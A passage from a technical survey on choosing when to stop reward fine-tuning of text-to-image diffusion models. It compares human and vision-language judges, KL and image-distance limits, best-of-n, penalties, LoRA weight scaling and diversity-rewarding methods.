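All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 500, which suggests that each comparison had its own 500 responses. That is enough to detect a preference of about 56%, and the smallest result, 63.6%, is six standard errors above an even split. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the responses were independent.

They may not have been, because Prabhudesai and colleagues don't say how many different prompts they used. If ten people judge each of 50 pairs, their answers to the same pair will tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.3 between those answers, the 500 responses are worth only

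500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 135

independent ones. When judgements are limited, showing many pairs to one person each is better than showing a few pairs to many people.

The study also compared methods at one checkpoint each, so it can't show whether an earlier or later AlignProp checkpoint would have done better. To compare variety, people need to see two grids, each with several images for one prompt, and say which is more varied.

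### Searching by halves

If quality rises once and then falls, people can find the best of 16 checkpoints in four comparisons, whereas comparing every neighbouring pair would take 15. The developer first asks them to compare checkpoints 8 and 9. If they prefer 9, quality is still rising there, so the best checkpoint is one of 9 to 16. If they prefer 8, it is one of 1 to 8. The developer then repeats this with the middle two of the remaining checkpoints until only one is left.

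Each comparison can also be smaller than the table above suggests, because the developer only has to choose a direction, not prove a difference. If people prefer the better checkpoint 60% of the time, it has about a 95% chance of winning a majority of 65 judgements. Four such comparisons take 260 judgements and have about an 81% chance of all being right. Close to the peak, the preference will be weaker than 60%, so mistakes will be more likely but also less harmful.

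A mistake early in the search is more serious. To reduce that risk, the developer can compare the checkpoints a third and two-thirds of the way through the range, then discard the loser and every checkpoint on the side away from the winner. For 16 checkpoints, this takes about seven comparisons instead of four, but the early comparisons are between checkpoints that probably differ more.

Both versions fail if quality has more than one peak. Suppose quality dips at checkpoint 9, recovers, and is highest at 12. People would prefer 8 to 9, and the search would discard the best checkpoint at the first comparison. A stretch where quality stays level causes a similar problem, because chance determines which checkpoint the majority prefers.

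Different qualities can also peak at different times. In the FLUX run trained on HPSv3, the measures of prompt match peaked well before the preference scores. People who weigh prompt match against beauty may not see quality rise once and then fall in such a run. The developer can reduce this problem by using one written criterion throughout the search, then comparing the chosen checkpoint with the base model and a few checkpoints from the discarded ranges.

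### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can make thousands of comparisons in the time a person makes a few dozen. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on images from 14 generators. In the table, agreement is the share of image pairs that the model and people ranked in the same order. The last column is the model's average rating minus people's, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

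| Criterion | Agreement among people | Agreement between the model and people | Model's rating minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 77% | 79% | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 73% | 76% | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 71% | 74% | −0.05 |
| Artifacts | 76% | 75% | +0.06 |

The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it was too lenient about artifacts such as unreadable text. A constant leniency would cancel out when a developer compares two checkpoints. But if the model is lenient because it overlooks flaws, its leniency will grow as flaws become more common and hide part of the decline in image quality.

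Agreement was also weaker where the images differed little in quality. For text-to-image prompts, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.79 for SDXL, an older generator with uneven results, but only 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, whose images nearly all scored highly. People also agreed less with each other about GPT-Image-1's images. Neighbouring checkpoints are likely to be hard to compare for the same reason.

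Agreement seems to be higher when judges answer checklists of specific yes-or-no questions than when they choose the better of two images. In *GenArena* (2026), which used paired images, the best judge tested, Qwen3-VL-32B, matched the human choice 68% of the time. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which used checklists for images generated from several reference pictures, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 each matched people on about 85% of 5,924 answers. *KnowVis* (2026), which used checklists to test world knowledge, reports 91% to 92% agreement for repeated runs and alternative judges.

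These percentages are not directly comparable, because two judges who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro in *MDMR-Bench* and 0.71 to 0.75 in *KnowVis*. If chance agreement on a choice between two images is 50%, the 68% in *GenArena* corresponds to 0.36. Agreement is therefore still higher with checklists, although part of the gap may arise because people agree less with each other about which image is better.

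None of those three benchmarks tests judges on checkpoints from a reward fine-tuning run. Bhatnagar's comparison comes closer, because one of its two models was fine-tuned on a reward. People and two automatic judges assessed the same 796 images. The detector-based judge works much like GenEval, the reward used for fine-tuning.

| Judge | Best-of-16 images judged correct | Fine-tuned model's images judged correct | Best-of-16 minus fine-tuned, in points |
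|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |
| Detector-based judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |

The vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, did not detect the fine-tuned model's lead over best-of-16, and the detector-based judge overstated it by a factor of two. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 34.7% of the best-of-16 images that people considered wrong, but only 18.8% of the fine-tuned model's. Another vision-language model had picked each best-of-16 image from 16 candidates, so the remaining mistakes tended to be ones that such models overlook. Two other vision-language judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, made the same error.

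Training on a vision-language model's score could have a similar effect, since it too favours images whose faults such models miss. The detector-based judge had the opposite bias, accepting 89.7% of the fine-tuned model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images. Using such a judge, or any second scorer that shares the reward's errors, would probably lead to keeping a checkpoint from too late in the run.

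More judgements can make up for random errors but not for biases like these. Suppose people prefer one checkpoint 60% of the time and a judge matches their choice in 68% of pairs, with errors equally likely in either direction. The judge will then prefer that checkpoint in

0.68 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.40 ≈ 54%

of pairs. Detecting this takes about 1,500 judgements instead of 195, which is affordable for a program.

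A developer can therefore use a vision-language judge to narrow a long run to a few checkpoints and leave the final choice to people. The judge should see each pair in both orders, in case it favours the image in one position. Before relying on the judge, the developer should test it on early and late images from the same run, as with any second scorer.

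## Stopping at a set distance from the original model

The developer can measure how far the fine-tuned generator has moved from the base model and stop when the distance reaches a set limit, even if the proxy reward is still rising. This rule requires no judgement about which images are better. It is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results for language models, where true quality peaked at a certain KL divergence from the original model. A generator that stays near the base model also has less opportunity to exploit the scorer's errors.

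In Passaro and colleagues' text-rendering runs, for example, the configuration with the weakest penalty would have met a reward target but exceeded a limit of 150 on the FID from the base model's images.

### KL divergence along the denoising path

The KL divergence between the two models' finished images would be a natural measure, but it requires the probability of each image, which is too hard to compute. Researchers compare the denoising paths instead. The fine-tuned model generates an image, and at each step the program also computes what the base model would do with the same half-finished image. With a sampler that adds random noise, both models' next steps follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance, σ². As Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, show, the KL divergence between two such steps is

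|μ_tuned − μ_base|² / (2σ²),

where the μ terms are the two means. The sum over all steps, averaged over many images, is the path KL. It is never smaller than the KL between the finished images, because discarding the intermediate steps can only make the two models harder to tell apart.

A low path KL therefore guarantees that the images are close to the base model's, but a high one does not show that they have changed. Suppose a "picture" is a single number made in one step from starting noise z:

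x = kz + σε, with k² + σ² = 1,

where z and ε are independent standard Gaussians. If fine-tuning changes k to −k, each starting noise leads to a different picture, but the pictures as a whole have exactly the same distribution as before. The KL between the pictures is zero, while the path KL is 2k²/σ². That is 3.6 nats for σ = 0.6 and 198 nats for σ = 0.1.

As σ shrinks to zero, the path KL grows without limit. A deterministic sampler adds no noise, so any difference between the models' predictions makes the path KL infinite and therefore useless for ranking checkpoints. The developer has to measure it with a random sampler, even if users generate images with a deterministic one.

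The result then depends on the sampler's settings. For the sampler in Flow-GRPO, Ping and colleagues' formulas simplify to

KL at time t = (Δt/2) · ((1 − t)/t) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · |v_tuned − v_base|².

Here t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), Δt is the step size, a sets the noise level, and v is the direction that each model predicts. Halving a from 0.7 to 0.35 makes the KL 2.9 times as large for the same difference in predictions. The same difference also adds 81 times as much to the KL at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Since the early steps, where t is near 1, mostly determine what the picture shows, path KL can rise sharply when only fine detail changes but only slightly when compositions become alike.

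Ping and colleagues fine-tuned two flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version of FLUX.2, on several rewards at once, then measured each model's KL from its base model. GenEval2 is a successor to GenEval, and the HPSv2 scores are for prompts not used in training.

| Method | Sampler | SD 3.5: KL × 1,000 | SD 3.5: GenEval2 | SD 3.5: HPSv2 | FLUX.2: KL × 1,000 | FLUX.2: GenEval2 | FLUX.2: HPSv2 |
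|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Flow-SDE | 3.81 | 39.9 | 0.349 | 0.79 | 46.8 | 0.357 |
| GRPO-Guard | Flow-SDE | 3.33 | 47.8 | 0.354 | 1.01 | 49.0 | 0.349 |
| Flow-DPPO | Flow-SDE | 2.49 | 48.1 | 0.360 | 0.49 | 57.7 | 0.368 |
| Flow-CPS | CPS | 3.18 | 44.6 | 0.343 | 1.66 | 47.1 | 0.364 |
| Flow-DPPO + CPS | CPS | 2.52 | 51.6 | 0.361 | 0.70 | 55.2 | 0.370 |

For each generator and sampler, the models closer to the base model scored higher on HPSv2. This pattern does not hold between samplers, because on FLUX.2, Flow-CPS had twice the KL of Flow-GRPO but a higher HPSv2 score. HPSv2 was apparently also one of the training rewards, so the pattern is only weak support for using distance as a sign of damage. Distance does not measure progress either, since in the same table Flow-GRPO moved furthest on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and had the lowest GenEval2 score.

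### Squared differences between predictions

Without the division by 2σ², the formula gives the squared difference between the two models' predictions, which stays finite with a deterministic sampler. Ping and colleagues note that earlier work dropped the division for numerical stability. Dai and colleagues used the squared difference between the two models' partly denoised images. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) used the difference between the two models' noise estimates. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) derives the link between such squared differences and the path KL.

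The squared difference takes little compute because it needs only one extra prediction from the base model at each step, and with LoRA, switching off the added matrices gives that prediction. But it shares path KL's main weakness. In the one-number example it averages 4k², even though the pictures have the same distribution. It also has no natural unit, so a value means little until the developer has seen images from the same setup at that value.

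### Comparing the images

The other measures use finished images, so they work with any sampler. The Fréchet distance compares the mean and covariance of image features. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

FID is the version of the Fréchet distance that uses features from the Inception network. A developer who uses the base model's own images as the reference doesn't need an outside collection.

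Pooling images from all prompts can hide mode collapse. Suppose a feature has a variance of 100 between prompts and 4 within each prompt. If the model starts to produce only one image per prompt, with the feature at that prompt's previous average, the pooled standard deviation falls only from 10.2 to 10, and the Fréchet distance from the original model is 0.04. Within each prompt, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0, and the distance is 4.

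Dai and colleagues therefore computed FID between the base model's and the fine-tuned model's images for each prompt, then averaged the results. As the reward rose, models trained without a penalty tended to produce low-fidelity images, while VARD's images stayed closest to the base model's.

Passaro and colleagues used 64 images per prompt, which is too few to estimate the covariance of Inception's 2,048 features accurately, so the distance between two batches from the same model would be well above zero. Per-prompt distances therefore need a baseline, which the developer can measure by comparing two batches from the base model made with different seeds.

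Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids estimating a covariance. In Passaro and colleagues' version, it is the average distance between a fine-tuned image and a base image, minus half the average distance between two fine-tuned images, and minus half the average distance between two base images. If both models produce the same distribution, these terms cancel. MMD can detect differences between distributions that have the same mean and covariance, and it needs no feature network because one can compute it on the generator's compressed arrays. However, distances between those arrays may not match what people notice.

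Diversity is a narrower measure. DreamSim is a vision model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. For one prompt, DreamSim diversity is

1 − (average cosine similarity between the features of two images).

The base model's value serves as the starting point, but the measure ignores any change that leaves the images equally varied.

Passaro and colleagues' results show that distance and diversity do not always change together. In this table, the two runs in each pair reached the same reward, but the second was also rewarded for DreamSim diversity. The researchers measured diversity with a part of DreamSim that training did not use.

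| Run | FID from the base model's images | Share of the base model's diversity kept |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, RAM | 117 | 56% |
| GenEval, RAM with diversity reward | 115 | 72% |
| Text rendering, RAM | 137 | 74% |
| Text rendering, RAM with diversity reward | 136 | 87% |

Within each pair, the FIDs are almost the same but diversity differs considerably. The text-rendering models also moved further from the base model than the GenEval models, yet kept more of its diversity. A distance limit chosen for one reward may therefore allow too much damage, or too little useful change, with another.

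### Where to put the limit

No published image fine-tuning run appears to have stopped at a KL limit. The nearest case is the method of He and colleagues, which makes the current model the new reference and continues training when the KL passes 0.0001 or after 100 updates without a reset. Passaro and colleagues measured distance and diversity but chose their checkpoints by reward.

Copying He and colleagues' 0.0001 as a stopping limit would be unwise, partly because programs calculate KL differently. Some sum the squared difference over all the numbers in the generator's array, while others average it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses 65,536 numbers for a 512 × 512 pixel image, so an average of 0.0001 would mean a total of about 6.6 nats per denoising step. Confusing the two conventions would make the limit tens of thousands of times too high or too low.

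The simplest way to set a limit is to measure the distance between a pilot run's best checkpoint and the base model, then stop later runs a little short of it. Unlike a step budget, this limit accounts for changes in training speed caused by a new learning rate or seed. It applies only to runs with the same generator, reward, prompts and sampler. For example, Jena and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at KL values where the larger SDXL still worked well.

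Another option is to fit Gao and colleagues' curve to human judgements from a pilot. Let d be the square root of the KL. Suppose people prefer the checkpoint at d = 1 to the base model in 73% of comparisons, and the one at d = 4 in 77%. The formula used to train reward models converts a preference p into a gain of log(p/(1 − p)), so the gains here are about 1.0 and 1.2. The fitted curve then peaks at d ≈ 2.7, or a KL of about 7 nats.

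With 140 judgements per checkpoint, each gain has a standard error of about 0.2. If the two gains were off by that much in opposite directions, the estimated peak would be at 2.1 or 4.3. Stopping at either point would still keep at least 84% of the best gain if the curve has the right shape. But that shape comes from language models, and two measurements are not enough to test it, so the developer needs at least a third measurement. For a single run, the developer could use the same judgements to compare the checkpoints directly. Fitting the curve is worth the effort only if the limit will be reused for several later runs.

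### Best-of-n as a ruler

Best-of-n sampling can give a KL value some meaning before any training. The developer draws n images from the base model for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If u is the share of the base model's images that score below the winner, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with a constant density of 1 for an ordinary image. The average logarithm of that ratio is

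log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 1.84 nats. Even n = 1,000 gives only 5.9.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers used to treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the true KL. For example, if a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is very unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with images generated from random noise.

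To set the limit, a developer can sample n images per prompt from the base model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Repeating this for n = 4, 16, 64 and so on shows where the selected images stop improving. If those at n = 64 look worse than those at n = 16, the reward model is already misleading on images the base model can produce, and 1.84 nats, the KL divergence from the base model at n = 16, is a reasonable limit.

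That limit is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because the developer can measure only the path KL. If the path KL is below 1.84 nats, the KL between the image distributions must be too. But the path KL may pass 1.84 nats almost immediately, while the images are still close to the base model's, so the rule could stop training far too early.

Equal KL values also don't imply equally good images. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which best-of-n achieved better results than reinforcement learning at the same KL. A fine-tuned generator at 1.84 nats may therefore be worse than best-of-16.

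KL in this direction also increases only a little when the model loses variety. A model that keeps only a tenth of the base model's images, in their original proportions, is log 10 = 2.3 nats away. The reverse divergence, which averages over the base model's images, is infinite here. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n on the reverse divergence, or 12.2 nats for n = 16.

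### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops before the true reward falls. The rule is based on how much proxy reward each unit of distance brings, rather than on a fixed distance limit.

They study problems with a finite number of states and actions. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The expected reward is a linear function of that point, so the proxy reward and the true reward each correspond to a direction. Let θ be the largest possible angle between these two directions.

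Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction. The set of possible policies has flat boundaries, and when training reaches one, it has to turn and continue along it. Suppose it now moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction may lie a further θ away, and if φ + θ exceeds 90°, the true reward may fall. The proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so training is safe only while

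proxy gain per unit of distance ≥ sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance.

With θ = 30°, the developer would stop when the gain per unit of distance fell below half its maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems such as grid worlds. Across 30,400 training results, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without early stopping, and in none with it. But the rule also gave up a large share of the reward, on average between 10% and 44% depending on the type and size of the problem, because it has to prevent a fall in every possible true reward within the angle θ. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small.

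The rule guarantees that the true reward won't fall only if θ is an upper bound on the real angle. If the real angle is larger, the rule may do no better than training without a stop. The rule also stops at the best point for the worst possible true reward if the proxy gain per unit of distance declines steadily during training. If it doesn't, the rule may stop at a worse point, but the guarantee still holds.

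Nobody knows θ for image generators. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the reward model's training data or from expert judgements. A rough estimate based on reward models' accuracy suggests that θ is large. If a reward model's scores and people's true preferences followed a joint Gaussian distribution, it would rank a share 1 − θ/180° of image pairs correctly. The best reward models are about 65% accurate on the ImageReward test set, which would imply a θ of 63°. The rule would then stop training once the gain per unit of distance fell below 89% of its maximum, probably very early.

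Even 63° would not be a safe bound. Disagreement among annotators makes the angle look larger than it is, but the scorer may be much less accurate on the strange images that long training produces. To set a safe bound, the developer would also need reliable human judgements of those images, which amounts to having the gold signal.

The rule is also hard to apply because it uses the straight-line distance between the two policies' lists of action frequencies, which is impractical to compute for an image generator. Replacing that distance with any of the measures above would lose the guarantee. A developer could imitate the rule by plotting the proxy reward against the square root of the KL and stopping when the curve flattens, but this would not have detected the decline in quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments. There, the proxy reward kept growing roughly in proportion to the square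 root of the KL while quality fell.

### Wanted change and lost variety

Both damage and the change a developer wants move a model away from the original, so the developer can't tell them apart by distance alone. If a studio fine-tunes a photographic generator to paint watercolours, every image should differ greatly from the base model's. A tight limit would stop training before the style had changed, and a loose one might allow mode collapse. Jena and colleagues describe this as a "reference mismatch" between the base model and people's preferences. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a model is limited in what new content it can learn if it is kept close to the original.

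The problem also affects rewards that have nothing to do with style. He et al. trained generators to draw as many as nine objects and then asked them for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. A model trained with a strong penalty that kept it close to the base model succeeded 9% of the time, and one trained without a penalty succeeded 28% of the time.

A limit on lost diversity is easier to defend. Few users want the same picture from every seed, whatever style they prefer, and a watercolour model can be as varied as a photographic one. Jena and colleagues designed a similar measure, Spectral Distance, which compares the spread of the images and is unaffected by a general shift in them. The developer can also state the limit in terms that others can understand and challenge, such as keeping at least 80% of the base model's variety for each prompt.

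That limit may still be strict, since it would have ended one of Passaro and colleagues' RAM runs on GenEval within the first 30 steps. Some of the lost variety may have been mistakes. If the base model leaves out the requested object in half of its images, correcting those images will make the whole set more alike. A diversity limit sets how much variety the developer is willing to give up for a higher reward, and quality may peak before or after training reaches that limit.

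Measured diversity also depends on the prompts. In Passaro and colleagues' text-rendering runs with the weakest penalty, the models kept only half of the base model's diversity on text prompts but 89% on DrawBench. An 80% limit measured on general prompts like DrawBench's would not have detected the larger loss on text prompts.

Diversity also doesn't measure the quality of individual images. In one of He and colleagues' GenEval experiments, diversity rose from 21.84 to 24.95 while the HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 9.27, a decline that a diversity limit would have missed. In another, which used a different training algorithm, HPSv3 rose to 12.17 and PickScore also improved, but diversity fell by a third, to 14.57, which those two scorers would have missed. A developer who sets a diversity limit therefore still needs a separate check on image quality.

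## Early stopping compared with penalties and weight scaling

A stopping rule selects among the checkpoints that a training run produces. The developer can also change the training, most often by adding a penalty for departing from the base model, or shrink the weight changes after the run. If either approach gives better images than every checkpoint of the plain run, even a perfect stopping rule would not achieve the best image quality available.

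### A penalty as another way to stop

Gao and colleagues trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using KL penalties of several weights. The penalties made the gold reward level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward was the same with a penalty as without one. The penalized runs only stopped at a smaller divergence, so they had no advantage over an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalized run.

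A rough calculation shows how the penalty weight takes over the role of the stopping point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and suppose the proxy reward grows as d. With a penalty of weight λ, training maximizes

d − λd²,

and settles at d = 1/(2λ). In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at d ≈ 2.72, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.18. Half that weight lets the model drift twice as far and keeps only 61% of the best gain. A developer without a gold signal has no more idea of the right λ than of the right step.

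Black and colleagues cited this finding when they chose DDPO checkpoints by hand instead of adding a penalty. The finding is weak evidence for a decision about image generators, because the gold signal was another reward model and the penalty test covered one size of language model and one size of proxy. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

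Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, slowed the model's drift from the original by discouraging large moves away from a recent version. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why. DDPO clips its updates in a similar way, but reward backpropagation has no such limit built in.

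A KL penalty may also work differently in a diffusion model than in a language model. Jena and colleagues point out that every word a language model produces is part of its answer, so it makes sense to apply the penalty to all of them. In a diffusion model, the penalty covers every denoising step, although only the last step yields the image.

### DRaFT's three-way test

Clark and colleagues compared the options directly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained on HPSv2 with the settings of their long runs and used PickScore as the held-out scorer. They tried three ways of limiting the damage:

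- keeping earlier checkpoints from the run
- training separate models with KL penalties of different weights
- multiplying the final LoRA weights by a constant below 1

The third method, LoRA scaling, worked best. A scaled layer computes W₀x + c·BAx, so c = 0 gives the base model and c = 1 the fine-tuned one. Intermediate values of c give images that blend smoothly between the two. The constant should multiply the product BA only once, because multiplying both A and B by 0.75 leaves 56% of the change instead of 75%.

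This experiment is the most relevant one for deciding whether to stop early, but PickScore is a weak metric for it because PickScore and HPSv2 share a CLIP backbone and probably some errors. If late training exploited flaws common to both, a scaled final model would retain part of that false gain, which would raise its PickScore. An early checkpoint would not have this gain, so the comparison could be biased towards scaling.

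The penalty might also have done better if it had covered all the denoising steps. Clark and colleagues penalized the squared difference between the two models' noise estimates at the last step only, but the early steps mostly determine what the picture shows. They also trained only one model per penalty weight, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with the random seed.

### Why scaling might beat stopping

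An early checkpoint contains whatever the model learned first. Scaling keeps a fixed share of everything it learned, including changes that came late.

Suppose the training loss is quadratic, with its minimum at the final weights and ten times as much curvature in one direction (steep) as in another (shallow). After time t, gradient descent has covered a share 1 − exp(−ht) of the distance from the base weights to the final weights in a direction of curvature h, so it gets close to the minimum much sooner in the steep direction. A penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the base weights gives a share h/(h + λ), which is also larger in the steep direction. In the table, each method is set to keep 75% of the change in the steep direction.

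| Method | Steep direction | Shallow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 75% | 13% |
| Penalty on squared weight distance | 75% | 23% |
| Scaling by 0.75 | 75% | 75% |

Whether this helps depends on what the model learns slowly. If it learns saturated colour quickly and a better match to the prompt slowly, scaling keeps more of what the developer wants. If it first learns to make better images and only later learns to exploit the scorer's flaws, stopping is the better choice. The difference between the two methods is also smaller in practice, because Adam adjusts its steps so that steep and shallow directions move at more similar speeds.

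Jena and colleagues show more formally that scaling by c is equivalent to adding a penalty of weight 1/c − 1 on the distance from the base weights, with each direction weighted by how steeply the loss rises along it. For c = 0.75, the weight is one third. The proof assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and the loss is bowl-shaped around it. But the optimum of unpenalized training is a single image per prompt, so any run worth scaling has stopped well short of it. The equivalence is therefore at best a rough guide.

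Weight decay, which Clark and colleagues used in all their runs, also pulls the LoRA matrices towards zero, but much more weakly. With a decay of 0.1 and learning rates that add up to about 0.38 over a long run, it would shrink a weight by about 4% if nothing else changed that weight.

### What each option costs

Early stopping and weight scaling need only one training run, while a penalty needs a new run for each penalty weight tried. The long DRaFT runs took about 8 hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 128 chip-hours, so testing five penalty weights would take about 640 chip-hours. Jena and colleagues report 32 H100 GPU-hours for each penalty weight they tried.

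Finding a good penalty weight for one generator may not narrow the search for another. With DRaFT, SDXL gave high-quality images at a weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1.

Another practical advantage of scaling is that the developer doesn't have to commit to one value. Clark and colleagues suggest that users could adjust the factor when generating images, much as they now adjust guidance strength. The factor can also take any value between 0 and 1, whereas early stopping is limited to the checkpoints saved during the run.

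Clark and colleagues trained a model on PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor together, and scaled its LoRA weights by 0.75 to reduce overfitting in the samples they published. They don't explain how they chose 0.75, and it would be a poor default for other runs. If the model's predictions change roughly in proportion to the LoRA weights, scaling by 0.75 reduces the path KL to about 56% of its former value. That reduction could be too small for a collapsed model and unnecessary for one that is still improving. Choosing the factor requires the same held-out scorers or human comparisons as choosing a checkpoint.

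Scaling also treats all denoising steps alike. Jena and colleagues argue that the early steps need more restraint than the late ones, so their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, starts sampling close to the base model's behaviour and gradually moves to the fine-tuned model's. It requires no further training, and in their user study it improved variety and quality over the plain DRaFT model. But Clark and colleagues found that images also benefited from using the LoRA weights early in sampling, so relying on the base model there may lose some of the improvement.

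### Equal reward is a tricky comparison

Newer methods change the training, and their developers often compare them with older methods at the same proxy reward. This comparison can make a method look better than early stopping when it isn't.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward. Comparing runs at equal proxy reward can therefore favor the penalized run, even though stopping each run at its peak would give the same gold reward. Suppose, using the same example curve, that a plain run reaches some proxy reward at d = 5 and a penalized run reaches it at d = 4. The gold gain is then 0.98 for the plain run and 1.23 for the penalized run, but both had already passed the same peak of 1.36.

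Matching on reward makes more sense when the reward measures something the developer needs. Someone who needs a generator to place objects correctly 96% of the time can't substitute an earlier checkpoint that does so only 80% of the time. Few developers have a reason to require a particular LAION score.

### Rewarding variety directly

Passaro and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this kind. They add a term to each image's reward that depends on the other images for the same prompt. In one version, the term is

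(average distance to the current model's other images) − (average distance to the base model's images).

The first part rewards an image for differing from the others in its group, and the second penalizes it for straying from what the base model would generate. Another version rewards only differences in DreamSim features.

At a GenEval score of 0.96, the DreamSim version had a diversity of 0.225, 29% higher than the 0.174 of RAM, the method it builds on. Its FID from the base model's images was also slightly lower, at 114 compared with 120. The version in the formula had a diversity of 0.196 and an FID of 111. The extra terms made each training step 3% to 9% longer.

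This comparison used the first checkpoint of each run to reach the target, so it included early checkpoints of the baseline. The RAM runs also had KL-style penalties, tried at several weights. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 increased diversity at a GenEval score of 0.95 from 0.170 to 0.184, but at weight 3 not all three seeds reached 0.96. The comparison has no RAM run without a penalty.

Stopping RAM at a GenEval score of 0.95 instead of 0.96 would not have closed the diversity gap. With a penalty weight of 2, its diversity was 0.170 at the lower score and 0.174 at the higher one. An even earlier checkpoint might have been more diverse, but its GenEval score would have been lower. For this task, changing the reward produced a combination of accuracy and diversity that no RAM checkpoint in the comparison matched.

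Clark and colleagues rewarded differences between images in the same batch while training on the LAION aesthetic predictor. A large weight on this term made the images more varied, but it also lowered their aesthetic score and made them overly stylized.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. An image's suspicion score is its batch percentile on the proxy reward minus the average of its percentiles on LAION and ImageReward. If an image beats 95% of its batch on text rendering, the proxy, but only 20% on LAION and 30% on ImageReward, its score is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

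GARDO also updates the reference model during training and gives extra weight to above-average images that look different from the others for the same prompt. Poor images get no extra weight, so training doesn't favor them for being unusual.

The table compares it with GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These GRPO runs used rewards that were not divided by their spread within each group of images. That division can turn tiny differences in score into a strong training signal, and removing it reduced the damage a little.

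| Run | Steps | Training reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering: base model | 0 | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text rendering: GRPO, no penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text rendering: GRPO, penalty on all images | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text rendering: GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Text rendering: GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |
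| GenEval: GRPO, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval: GRPO, penalty on all images | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval: GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the reward of the runs without a penalty and kept its held-out scores much closer to the base model's. Its scores in the diversity column are somewhat inflated, because the vision model used to measure diversity, DINOv3, is also used to compute GARDO's bonus for unusual images.

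This comparison is less informative about early stopping because it compares the methods after a fixed number of steps, and earlier GRPO checkpoints appear only in plots of the scores during training. A plain GRPO checkpoint with a text reward of 0.86 might have matched the held-out scores of the run with a penalty on all images.

The counting experiment offers some evidence that GARDO does more than slow the damage. GARDO and unpenalized GRPO both scored 0.77 on the training task, but GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO.

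### Following the gradient with more restraint early on

The third method is for rewards with a usable gradient. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, describe SQDF, which trains individual denoising steps. After each step, a second network predicts the finished image in one jump, and the reward's gradient passes back through that prediction. The loss for step t, counting down to 1 at the last step, is

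−γ^(t−1) · reward + α · KL,

where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the reward counts about 175 times less at the first denoising step than at the last, while the penalty weight α stays the same. SQDF therefore holds the early steps close to the base model and gives the late ones more freedom, much as Jena and colleagues recommend.

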